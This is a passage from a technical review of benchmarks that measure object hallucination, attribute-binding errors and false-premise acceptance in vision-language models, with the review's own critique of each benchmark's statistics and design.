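The estimate would also depend on the choice of the fourth option. If there is no flower in the photograph, a model that guesses among the visible objects will choose the toothbrush more often than the flower, and the calculation will overcount misidentifications. A flower in a vase on the same desk would be a fairer comparison. Even then, a model might ignore the name sks and describe whichever mug it detected first. Repeating the test without the reference images would help detect this, because such a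 model would choose the toothbrush just as often without them.

Oh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models*, trace errors to particular lookalikes without giving the model answers to choose from. They store photos of people, animals and objects, each with a conversation about a specific place, date or event. The model then has to caption a new picture using the relevant details from these conversations. For each stored photo of a subject in the new picture, they also store the two most similar-looking photos of subjects that aren't in it. If the caption mentions an event from a lookalike's conversation, the model has probably matched the wrong photo, though it may just have copied from its history indiscriminately. A second language model reads only the caption and answers questions about the relevant events and the lookalikes' events.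 For the lookalikes' events, the right answer is that the caption doesn't include the information. A caption with no personal details would lead to the right answer on every lookalike question, so the researchers also score how many relevant details the caption includes.

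## Yes-or-no questions about absent objects and borrowed attributes

Tests with ordinary categories, such as chairs and cars, can be much larger than tests with one user's belongings, because researchers can reuse photographs that people have already labelled. They also need no reference images, so a model cannot fail because of poor reference photos. Most of these tests use yes-or-no questions about objects that are not in the picture. A few are closer to confusing questions because they borrow a feature from another object. For example, they ask whether a road sign is green when only the tree beside it is.

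### Why the share of "yes" answers matters

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which became the standard test for object hallucination. Earlier researchers had counted the absent objects that a model mentioned in its captions, but this count depended heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues found that 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were absent when they asked for a short caption, and 18.8% when they asked for a brief description.

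POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It usually uses 500 photos from MSCOCO, a collection in which people labelled objects in 80 categories. Each photo has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The "random" version picks the absent objects at random, the "popular" version picks the most common ones in the collection, and the "adversarial" version picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photo. For a photo of plates on a table, the random version might ask about a zebra and the adversarial version about a fork.

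One early VLM, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. Its recall was a perfect 100%, but its accuracy was 50%, since half the objects were absent. Even the main score on POPE, called F1, makes this model look better than it is. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA answered "yes" 95.4% of the time on the random version, and its F1 was hardly better, at 68.7%. A model that always answered "no" would also be right half the time, but its F1 would be zero.

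This is why researchers need to report the share of "yes" answers. Because POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, its accuracy is also its balanced accuracy, and the two kinds of error can be worked out from the accuracy A and the share of "yes" answers Y:

r = A + Y − ½ and s = A − Y + ½

where r is recall and s is the negative accuracy. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, had an accuracy of 88.7% on the random version and 74.4% on the adversarial one, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 55.2% to 69.0%. Its recall was therefore about the same on both, at 93% to 94%, but it wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of the random absent objects and 45% of the adversarial ones. It seems to have relied partly on which objects usually appear together, a shortcut that works whenever the fork really is on the table.

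Training on other tasks can also change how often a model answers "yes". Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1,996 three-option questions about position, colour, number and parts, none of which asked whether an object was present. The model's share of "yes" answers on adversarial POPE questions still rose from 43.0% to 61.7%. Its recall rose by 14 points and its precision fell by 15. Accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 77.0%, which understates how much the model's behaviour changed.

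### When label errors outweigh the differences between models

By early 2025, POPE could no longer reliably separate good models. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models and found that their accuracy, averaged over the three versions, ranged only from 87.1% to 90.5%. Two people also relabeled all 500 photos for the study. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those officially answered "no", 1.7% were mislabeled and 4.3% were ambiguous. About 5.5% of all the questions were therefore mislabeled, which is more than the 3.4-point gap between the best and worst models.

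In many of the labelling errors, the original labellers had misidentified an object, recording a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already reported similar errors, such as a plate labelled as a bowl. The scoring on these questions rewarded models for repeating the labeller's mistake and penalised them for recognising the object correctly.

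Most of the errors were in "yes" labels, which favoured models that readily answered "yes". After correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous questions, Neuhaus and Hein found that InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place by average F1. PaliGemma2-3B, which had answered "yes" less often, rose from fourteenth to fourth. On the random version, most models' false reports of absent objects roughly doubled. InternVL2.5-78B went from 12 to 33, still only about 2% of the absent objects. Better labels therefore didn't solve the other problem, that many models now got more than 90% right on both kinds of question.

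### Choosing absent objects for each photograph

One way to make the test harder is to choose more misleading absent objects. POPE's adversarial version considers which objects usually appear together but not what a particular photo looks like. A round lamp might resemble a clock, for instance, even if lamps and clocks rarely appear together. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, therefore used CLIP to choose absent objects for each photo in a benchmark called HOPE. For a photo x and an absent object d, they calculated

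h(x, d) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(d))

where E_I and E_T are the vectors that CLIP produces for the photo and for a short text naming the object. A high score means that the photo looks to CLIP as though it might contain the object.

They applied this to 2,000 photos from Objects365, a collection with 365 labelled categories, and asked about six present and six absent objects per photo. When they chose the absent objects by co-occurrence, as in POPE, six open models had a precision of 81.2% to 86.8%. When they used CLIP to choose them instead, precision was 71.5% to 81.4%. Recall did not change, because the present objects were the same. These figures imply that the models wrongly answered "yes" for 11% to 19% of the co-occurring objects and 16% to 31% of the objects chosen with CLIP.

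Some of those "yes" answers may have been right. If a photo contains an object that nobody labelled, CLIP tends to give that object a high score, and HOPE then treats it as a particularly misleading absent object. Neuhaus and Hein found a similar pattern in POPE, where 9.5% of the "no" labels in the adversarial version were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 1.6% in the random version. Xie and colleagues describe a manual check for another part of HOPE but not for these objects.

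They also combined CLIP's choices with the co-occurring objects and with objects whose names were similar in meaning to those in the photo. Precision then fell to between 54.5% and 67.8%, probably in part because the combined list was longer. The reported percentages imply that it produced 85% to 90% as many false reports as the three separate lists together, so it probably contained up to 18 absent objects per photo, compared with only six present ones. That imbalance alone would lower precision, as with the user's mug that appeared in only a few photos.

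### Trains in offices and missing sports balls

Most objects appear where people expect them, so a model can often use the setting to guess what is present. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when this guess is wrong. In one example, GPT-4o missed a prominent train in an office. In another, it reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

To find unexpected objects, ORIC gives GPT-4o the names of the objects that take up the most space in a photo, without the photo itself, and asks whether each of the smaller objects is likely to be there. If GPT-4o answers "no", the object becomes a candidate for a question whose correct answer is "yes". To find absent objects that the setting suggests, ORIC searches for a similar-looking photo and uses CLIP to rank the objects missing from the original by how well they fit the similar one. A photo of a kitchen without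 an oven might lead to a question about an oven. ORIC has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

GPT-4o scored 86.8% on POPE and 75.5% on ORIC by macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "yes" and "no". InternVL3-9B, the best of the 18 VLMs on ORIC, scored 88.7% on POPE and 76.9% on ORIC. Questions about present and absent objects both contributed to the drop. When objects were chosen at random, InternVL3 recognised 80.9% of the present ones and rejected 97.8% of the absent ones. It recognised only 68.8% of present objects that were unexpected in the setting and rejected 81.8% of absent objects that suited the setting.

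The unexpected objects were also smaller on average, since they came from the smaller half of the objects in each photo, but size does not explain the whole effect. GPT-4o recognised 94.9% of large objects in POPE and 87.4% in ORIC. This fits Seifi and colleagues' finding that personalised models often reported a target when only its usual surroundings were visible. The models tested in ORIC date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may rely less on the setting.

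ORIC also shows that models with opposite biases can get almost the same score. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision never answered "yes" and had a macro F1 of 33.3%. Chameleon-7B answered "yes" 99.3% of the time and scored 34.1%.

Li, Ling and colleagues call a missed object a misidentification. Here, the term applies only if the model mistook the train for something else, and a "no" alone does not show whether it did.

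### Is the road sign green?

A question about an object's feature can reveal more than a question about its presence if the false feature comes from a known source. In another part of HOPE, Xie and colleagues kept the real object but gave it the false description that CLIP scored highest for the photo. On 500 MSCOCO photos, the six models' precision was between 9.0 and 23.5 points lower than on POPE's adversarial questions. But the false description didn't have to match anything else in the photo, so a wrong answer reveals little about what caused the error.

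In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) pair each photo with two questions about whether an object is present and four about the colour, material or shape of a present object. Half of the feature questions name a false feature. Pham and Schott chose the false features at random, by popularity or by co-occurrence, as in POPE, or took them from another object in the same photo, a method they call image-based. This last method makes H-POPE the most similar to the confusing question among tests with ordinary categories.

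In one example, a photo shows a road sign and a green tree. The image-based method takes "green" from the tree to form the question "Is the road sign green?" If the sign is white and a model answers "yes", it is unlikely to have mistaken the tree for a sign. It may have found the sign but given it the tree's colour, or it may have answered "yes" because many road signs are green or because it tends to answer "yes". To distinguish these explanations, one could ask about a colour that is just as common for road signs but absent from the photo, such as blue. If the model answers "yes" more often for green than for blue, the green in the photo has probably influenced it.

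The image-based and random versions of H-POPE allow a rough comparison of this kind. The table gives the percentage of feature questions that three models answered correctly.

| Source of the false feature | mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.2 | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| Popular | 66.3 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Co-occurrence | 57.5 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| Another object in the photo | 57.1 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

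Pham and Schott conclude that the image-based questions were the hardest for every model. Their figures clearly support this only for InstructBLIP. On all questions combined, LLaVA did slightly worse with co-occurrence, and mPLUG-Owl did slightly worse with random choices.

Applying the formula for POPE to the shares of "yes" answers gives the rates at which each model wrongly accepted false features. InstructBLIP accepted about 15% of the random features, 21% of the co-occurring ones and 25% of those borrowed from another object in the photo. LLaVA accepted about a third in all three cases, so its "yes" to a green road sign would be weak evidence that it had borrowed the colour from the tree.

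The usual bias towards "yes" did not extend to every kind of question. mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 92% or 93% of questions about objects but only 38% to 45% of questions about features. A correction for bias should therefore be based on the same kind of question it is applied to. Some errors also came from the labels. In one published exchange, the model denied that a fence was iron, saying it was metal, and H-POPE counted this as wrong because the fence had both labels.

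Pham and Schott also mapped which parts of the photo most influenced LLaVA's answers. In the examples they show, these areas often covered the right object, and the maps looked much the same for right and wrong answers. A model that had found the sign but given it the tree's colour would produce such a map. The examples are too few to show how common this is, and an area's influence on an answer does not prove that the model had identified the object there.

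### Matching features to the right object

Giving the tree's colour to the sign is a failure of attribute binding, the matching of features to the objects they belong to. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate this with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle and one of a blue square and a red circle. Both contain the same colours and shapes, so a model that only detects which features are present cannot tell the pictures apart. People make binding errors too, especially when they see several objects too briefly to attend to them one by one.

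In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it coloured letters one at a time and compared the vectors it produced. The vector for a green T partly resembled those for a green L and a red T. If the model had stored each combination of colour and letter separately, a green T would have been no more similar to a green L than to a red L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features and at 0.63 with that expected from separate combinations.

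This sharing lets a model that has learned "green" and "T" separately recognise a combination it has never seen, but it also makes similar objects interfere with each other. When Haputhanthri and colleagues asked the model to find a particular letter among many, its attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape.

They then trained one version of the model to list the position, shape and colour of each letter before answering, and another to answer directly. The training pictures had only one target among 50 letters. Both versions did almost perfectly on new pictures with one target. Adding more targets should have made it easier to find at least one, but only the version that listed the letters still did well. The other version had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only for pictures like those in training. Listing the letters also directed more of the model's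 attention to the target and less to the other letters. This method worked well for simple shapes, but it would be harder to train a model to list objects for every kind of question.

Assouel and colleagues found that VLMs keep track of objects partly by their positions, and traced binding errors to failures in this process. Binding can therefore fail even when a model has detected every colour and shape correctly.

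### The colour of the car next door

Photographs are a harder test because a wrong colour can come from several sources. In Chodavarapu's three-option colour questions, one wrong option was usually the colour of another object in the picture, and the second was unrelated. When models answered wrongly, they chose the other object's colour 62% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This preference was statistically significant only for LLaVA-NeXT, which made few errors (the percentages imply 17 of 22 were the other object's colour).

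To check whether the pictures were responsible, Chodavarapu replaced them with plain grey images, and the preference for near-miss answers disappeared. But when another model was given a differently worded prompt, the preference persisted without the pictures on questions about position and number. A wrong answer that fits the picture may therefore come partly from the wording. In a separate comparison over 200 images, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with object hallucination, so the two problems may be largely separate, though the measurements were noisy.

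Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, ran a larger test with objects of the same kind. They collected 524 photos containing rows of three to six people, cars, bottles or other objects with distinguishable colours, and wrote 9,580 questions, such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the row. On average, five open models misbound on 19.84% of all questions, and two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, on 7.55%.

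About 81% of these errors matched an object next to the target, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But most rows had only three objects, so a wrong object would often be next to the target by chance. In a row of n objects, another object chosen at random is next to the target 2/n of the time on average. Given the row sizes, about 60% of errors would match a neighbour if they were spread evenly over the other objects. Neighbours do seem to matter, but less than the 81% suggests.

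A wrong colour also does not show that binding failed. A model asked about the third car from the left may miscount and correctly report the colour of the second, which is a misidentification. Or it may look at the right car but misread silver as white, which happens to be the colour of another car.

Xu and colleagues also cropped the photos closely around the target and asked for the colour of the object shown. The table gives the misbinding rate as a percentage of questions, before and after cropping.

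| Model | Whole photo | Cropped photo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.2 | 9.0 |

Cropping helped LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-V a great deal, so the other objects must have caused many of their errors. But after cropping, the models no longer had either to find the right car or to keep its colour separate from the colours of the others, so we can't tell from the improvement which difficulty mattered more.

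Cropping removed most of the neighbouring car from the photo, so the models can rarely have copied its colour. Yet InternVL3 and the two commercial models gave another object's colour about as often for cropped photos as for whole ones, or slightly more often. Many of their errors on the whole photos may therefore have been misread colours that happened to match another object. Cropping could also have caused new errors by removing useful context, which would hide a real reduction in binding errors.

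Asking models to list the objects and their colours from left to right before answering had mixed results. InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.0% to 9.7%, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 31.8%. These models were only told to make a list, unlike the models that Haputhanthri and colleagues trained.

### Finding the mug but describing it wrongly

A wrong answer to a confusing question can come from a binding error instead of a misidentification. Suppose the user's red mug, sks, stands on a book, while a colleague's blue mug stands on a tray. A model that says sks is standing on a tray may have mistaken the blue mug for sks, which is a misidentification, or it may have found the red mug but attributed the blue mug's location to it, which is a binding error. Confusion QA would count both as the same wrong answer, although better recognition of sks would prevent only the misidentification.

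Binding errors are one possible reason better identification did little to improve Online-PVLM's answers about its targets. The model may often have found sks and then given it another object's features.

Asking about several features would help separate the two errors. A model that has mistaken the colleague's mug for sks should say that sks is blue, stands on a tray and holds a toothbrush. A model that has found the right mug but sometimes confuses features would more often get one feature wrong than all three. If it confused each feature 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three wrong once in 1,000 cases. But the errors may not be independent. If a model keeps track of objects by position, as Assouel and colleagues found, one failure could give sks every feature of the other mug.

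Asking the model to point to sks is more direct. If it points to the red mug but says sks is on a tray, it has identified the mug and made a mistake about its surroundings. The two questions should be in separate conversations, because pointing to an object before describing it may prevent the binding error the test is meant to find.

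## PVFH-Bench: separating visual resemblance from a false premise

A model that gives the doll's brand as "SONY" may have confused two objects or accepted a false premise, and a Confusion QA score combines the two errors. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the causes of these errors separately. They asked ten VLMs about objects that were not in the picture. Some of these objects resembled something that was, and they worded some questions as if the absent object were there. The models did worst on questions that combined resemblance with a false premise.

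### Leading questions, from witnesses to models

Psychologists studied the effect of false premises on people long before VLMs existed. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident. Loftus then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of those whose question had not mentioned one.

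The word "barn" might have had this effect even without the false premise, so Loftus ran another experiment. After a different film, one group answered direct questions about absent things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that assumed those things were there, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. A third group answered neither kind. A week later, the students said they had seen the absent things 15.6% of the time after direct questions, 29.2% after false premises and 8.4% after neither. The difference between the first and third groups was not statistically significant, so the false premise seems to have mattered more than the mention of the object.

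These experiments measured memory after a week, whereas a VLM answers immediately, with the picture still available. An earlier study that Loftus describes is a closer parallel. People questioned immediately after watching a film of a crash were more likely to report seeing an item if the question used "the", as in "the broken headlight", than if it used "a", whether or not the film had shown the item.

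Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, found a similar effect in VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said that a picture contained no cat, but when asked what colour the cat was, it described one. Their benchmark, MAD-Bench, has 1,000 misleading questions, 778 of them about absent objects. GPT-4V resisted 82.8% of the misleading questions, while most of the open models resisted fewer than half. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, tested models on 304 false-premise questions and others about hard-to-see details. One version of LLaVA got 2.3% of the false-premise questions right and 30.6% of those about details. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the false-premise questions (80.4%) than on those about details (57.3%), so skill at one kind of question doesn't always come with equal skill at the other.

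Qian and colleagues noticed that some models mistook an object in the picture for the absent one in the question. But neither benchmark compares absent objects that resemble something in the picture with ones that don't, so they can't show how much the resemblance matters.

### A newspaper, a magazine and four questions

PVFH-Bench makes this comparison using 258 photos from MSCOCO. For each photo, the VLM Qwen3.5-Plus chose a clearly visible object and a lookalike, an absent object that someone might mistake it for at a glance. In one photo, a person on a bench holds a newspaper, and the lookalike is a magazine. A model also named an ordinary absent object for each photo, such as a television.

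Each photo has four questions. Two ask directly whether an object is in the picture, and two assume that an absent object is there and ask about its position or size. The table illustrates them with the newspaper photo and gives the average accuracy over 15 sets of answers. All ten models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and five of them also answered with it.

| Question | Correct response | Average accuracy (%) |
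|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.36 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.78 |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | Reject the premise | 72.76 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | Reject the premise | 43.51 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most carefully controlled, because only the absent object changes while the question template and grading criteria stay the same. Replacing the ordinary object with the lookalike lowers accuracy by 29.25 points. The language model Qwen3.5-Flash graded the answers. Wang, Cui and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers given without reasoning, and found a drop of 27.99 points, close to the 26.75 points from Qwen3.5-Flash's grades of the same answers.

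Results varied widely around the average. Gemma-3-4B rejected only 19.4% of the false premises about ordinary objects and 1.9% of those about lookalikes, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Resemblance had a much larger effect on LLaMA-3.2-11B, which rejected 86.4% of the false premises about ordinary objects but only 46.9% of those about lookalikes. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on lookalikes, rejecting 74.8% of the false premises when it answered without reasoning.

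One person checked a sample of the labels and confirmed 41 of 43 objects labelled as present and 113 of 114 labelled as absent. The same person graded 200 responses without seeing the automatic grades and agreed with 95.5% of them. Agreement was lowest, at 92.0%, on questions that assumed the lookalike was there, but that is still far too high for grading errors to explain the 29-point drop.

The check does not show how well people would do on the test. The instructions for choosing lookalikes give crow and raven as a suitable pair, but many people could not tell these birds apart in a photo. Someone who sees a crow and hears a question about "the raven" might reasonably say where the bird is. Even Qwen3.5-Plus, which had chosen the lookalikes because they were absent, later classified 52 of the 258 as present.

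### The combination that is missing

To measure how resemblance and a false premise interact, researchers need all four combinations of two kinds of absent object and two kinds of question. PVFH-Bench has only three, because it includes no direct questions about whether the ordinary absent object, such as the television, is in the picture.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, include this question in HalluScope but leave out a different combination. For each picture, they chose two absent objects, one at random and one that often appears alongside the objects in the picture. They asked directly about both, then asked a question that assumed the second was there. For a baseball game, the direct questions were about a statue and a baseball cap, and the last question was about the logo on the cap. The table compares the averages from PVFH-Bench with those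 of five open models on one of HalluScope's two sets of 3,000 images.

| Absent object | Kind of question | PVFH-Bench (%) | HalluScope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or random | Direct | not tested | 93.2 |
| Ordinary or random | Assumes it is there | 72.8 | not tested |
| Lookalike or likely in the scene | Direct | 77.8 | 69.8 |
| Lookalike or likely in the scene | Assumes it is there | 43.5 | 40.2 |

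The missing score matters because it determines how much harm resemblance does without a false premise. If x is what the PVFH-Bench average would be on direct questions about ordinary absent objects, then the extra harm from combining the two causes is

(72.76 − 43.51) − (x − 77.78) = 107.03 − x

percentage points. Since x cannot exceed 100, the combination costs at least 7 points more than the two separate effects added together. If x is about 93, as in HalluScope, the extra cost is about 14 points.

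But a drop from 93% to 78% may be more serious than it looks, because errors triple. When the question assumes the object is there, replacing the ordinary object with a lookalike cuts the ratio of right answers to wrong ones from about 2.7 to 0.8, a factor of 3.5. If x is 93, the same replacement in a direct question cuts the ratio from about 13 to 3.5, a factor of 3.8. On this measure, resemblance does about as much harm with a false premise as without one. The results show that resemblance and the false premise both matter, but whether they reinforce each other depends on the missing score and the measure used.

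### What else changes with the question

Resemblance may not explain all of the 29.25-point drop, because a lookalike is also likely to fit the scene. Limes, for example, are found in most of the places where lemons are. The ordinary absent objects only had to be absent, and the model that chose them named just 36 kinds of object for the 258 photos, compared with 160 kinds of lookalike. If many of them were out of place, a model could reject them without looking closely. In HalluScope, choosing objects that fit the scene lowered accuracy on direct questions by about 23 points on average, even though the objects didn't have to resemble anything in it. A better control for the magazine would be something that people often have with them on a bench but that doesn't look like a newspaper, such as an umbrella.

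The false-premise question also changes the answers on offer, which makes the effect of the premise hard to isolate. "Is the magazine in the image?" can be answered correctly with "no", but "Is the magazine in the upper or lower half?" offers only two wrong answers, so the model has to object without being prompted to. In *DRScaffold* (2026), a small VLM's accuracy on 156 false-premise questions rose from 9.0% to 76.3% when the prompt mentioned that the answer could be "None". However, its answer and reasoning were both correct on only 21.2% of the questions, so it may often have chosen "None" without working out what was wrong.

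The wrong answers could show more about misidentification than PVFH-Bench records. A model that mistakes the newspaper for a magazine should give the newspaper's position, but one that goes along with the question could name either half of the picture. The benchmark counts both answers as the same error. Comparing each wrong answer with the newspaper's actual position would help distinguish the two causes, especially if researchers did the same for the television questions to see how often the positions match by chance.

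This would work only for the three of the eight question templates that don't mention the real object. The other five mention both objects, as in "Is the magazine to the left or right of the newspaper?" A model that had mistaken the newspaper for the magazine would have no newspaper to compare it with, unless it treated one object as two. An answer of "left" is therefore hard to explain as simple misidentification.

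### Models that had already said no

Wang, Cui and colleagues also checked whether models that accepted a lookalike object when a question assumed it was in the photo had correctly rejected it when asked directly. When the models reasoned step by step, this was true of more than two thirds of their errors on questions that assumed the lookalike was there. The researchers conclude that resemblance alone does not explain many of the failures.

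That conclusion is reasonable, but it already follows from the average scores. The five models tested with reasoning were wrong on 59.8% of the questions that assume the lookalike, and on only 18.8% of the direct ones. Even if every photo that caused an error on the direct question also caused one on the question assuming the lookalike, about 69% of the errors on the latter would still come from photos where the direct answer was right. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the share would be about 81%.

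The figure therefore can't show whether rejecting the magazine once makes a model less likely to accept it later. To find out, researchers would need to compare the error rate on photos where the model had rejected the lookalike with the rate on photos where it had not. A much higher rate in the second group would suggest that poor recognition contributes to the errors even when the question has a false premise.

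### When reasoning makes the error worse

Step-by-step reasoning worsened the performance of the five models that could run with or without it, although it might be expected to help because it lets a model check the premise before answering. The table gives the models' average accuracy as a percentage.

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | 98.0 | 97.7 |
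| Is the lookalike there? | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Assumes an ordinary absent object is there | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Assumes the lookalike is there | 60.93 | 40.16 |

Reasoning hardly changed the answers to direct questions, so it does not seem to have made the models worse at recognising objects. It hurt performance when the question had a false premise, and the drop was about twice as large for lookalikes as for ordinary objects. All five models did worse on the lookalikes with reasoning than without it. The results for ordinary objects were less consistent. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 93.8% to 63.2%, while Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 81.4% to 87.2%.

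For the two Qwen3-VL models, "with reasoning" means a separately trained version, so the difference may come from the training rather than the reasoning. The two Seed models are better evidence because users can adjust how much the models reason. Neither improved consistently as reasoning increased from minimal to high.

One of the published reasoning traces shows how a model can reject a premise and then answer anyway. The question asked whether the licence plate was to the left or right of the street sign, but the picture had no licence plate. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that there was none, then added, "But I have to answer the question." It considered two signs that the user might have mistaken for a licence plate, one of which would make the answer "right" and the other "left". It chose "right", and its final answer did not mention that the licence plate was missing.

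The model had stated that the object was absent, so this is not a misidentification. It is close to what *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) calls post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model acknowledges the right answer and then reinterprets the picture to fit the user's mistaken belief. The trace for the newspaper photo is more ambiguous, because the model called the object "a newspaper or a large magazine" and then gave its position as the magazine's. It could have been unsure what the object was or accommodating the user.

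A language model sorted the traces in which a model had rejected the lookalike when asked directly but then accepted it. The most common cause of the error was treating the real object as evidence for the absent one. This suggests that the models were looking for something to fit the question. The wording of the templates may have encouraged this, however, because if a question mentions the newspaper, the reasoning probably will too.

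The same problem affects the measurements of attention, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of the picture as it writes. Wang, Cui and colleagues measured attention to the real object in 50 photos, both when the question asked directly about the lookalike and when it assumed the lookalike was there. With the false premise, average attention per word or word fragment was about 7% lower during the reasoning and 17% higher during the answer. They take this as evidence that the model stays fixed on the newspaper. But the median during the answer hardly changed, from 0.0024 to 0.0025, so a few photos may account for most of the increase. A model also has to attend to the newspaper to identify what is to its left. Measuring attention to the newspaper during the question about the television would show how much of the effect comes from the lookalike.

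Results on whether reasoning helps are mixed across studies. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that eight reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. In *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which tests how well models re-examine an image, the standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60.0% and the reasoning version 31.8%.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in some tests without images. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested factual claims using questions with increasingly strong built-in assumptions. Between the weakest and strongest assumptions, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 61.6% without reasoning, but only from 68.2% to 67.3% with it. GPT-OSS 20B lost about 15 points without reasoning and 16 with a medium amount, though it was more accurate overall when it reasoned. *HalluWorld* (2026)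 found that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it could observe from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Reasoning seems to help when the evidence settles the question and the model uses it, and to hurt when the model can invent a plausible story, as it can in a forced choice about a missing licence plate.

### Correcting the user and helping anyway

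If a user asks where the magazine is, the model might reply, "I don't see a magazine, but there is a newspaper in the lower half." This may be the most useful answer, because it corrects the mistake and probably tells the user what they wanted to know. The two automatic graders disagreed most on answers of this kind.

Seed-2.0-Lite often answered in this way. Under the first grader, it rejected 68.6% of the false premises about lookalikes, the second-highest score. GPT-5.4-mini graded mixed answers more strictly and gave it 54.3%, the fourth-highest score. The difference is 37 of the 258 answers. The written grading rules count an answer as correct if it says the object is missing, so the first grader seems closer to the rules here. However, some of the mixed answers were less helpful because they gave a position for the absent object as if it were there.

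*MMOOC* (2026) treats false premises differently. Its instructions call for yes-or-no questions that contain a false or irrelevant assumption but still have a definite answer, such as whether a picture shows France's capital "given that it was built in 1800". A model that only rejected the premise, without answering the main question, would lose credit. The two benchmarks are compatible because the magazine has no position if it isn't there, whereas a picture can show Paris even if the stated date is wrong. But a model trained only to object would do badly on MMOOC, and training it only to answer would hurt its performance on PVFH-Bench.

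Two separate grades would make the mixed answers easier to interpret. One could record whether the answer noted that the magazine was absent, and the other whether any claims about the newspaper were correct. An answer that gave the newspaper's position without mentioning the missing magazine would fail the first grade and might pass the second, while an answer of only "there is no magazine" would pass the first.

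### Why models go along with the question

Models may accept false premises because their training rewards them for answering, an explanation that *From Knowing to Abstaining* proposes for a similar gap. When eight open models were asked questions about photos, they declined only 11.4% of those that could not be answered from the photo. When asked instead to judge whether the photo contained enough information, they identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions. For three commercial models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%. Some of that gain was only caution, since the commercial models also wrongly rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions when judging them, compared with 2.0% when answering them.

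The study also found that a small Qwen model's internal vectors distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the model failed to use this information and simply answered. The vectors separated the two kinds of question with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The licence-plate trace seems to be a visible example of the same gap between what a model detects and what it answers.

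The choice of training questions can make the problem worse. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that a model trained only on questions about objects that are present has no reason to learn to check for them. In its examples, models trained this way described a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter, and oranges when it showed strawberries. A version of the same model that was trained to describe pictures named the real object and rejected the premise. These are a few selected examples, but like PVFH-Bench, they combine a false premise with a similar object.

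Khayatan and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that fit the picture over answers that accepted a false premise. After training, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 84.7% of HalluScope's false premises, up from 5.9%, and Qwen2-VL rejected 82.8%, up from 58.0%. But part of this improvement came from rejecting more premises of every kind, including true ones. On questions with true premises in another benchmark, CP-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 100% to 72.4% and Qwen2-VL from 88.0% to 69.6%.

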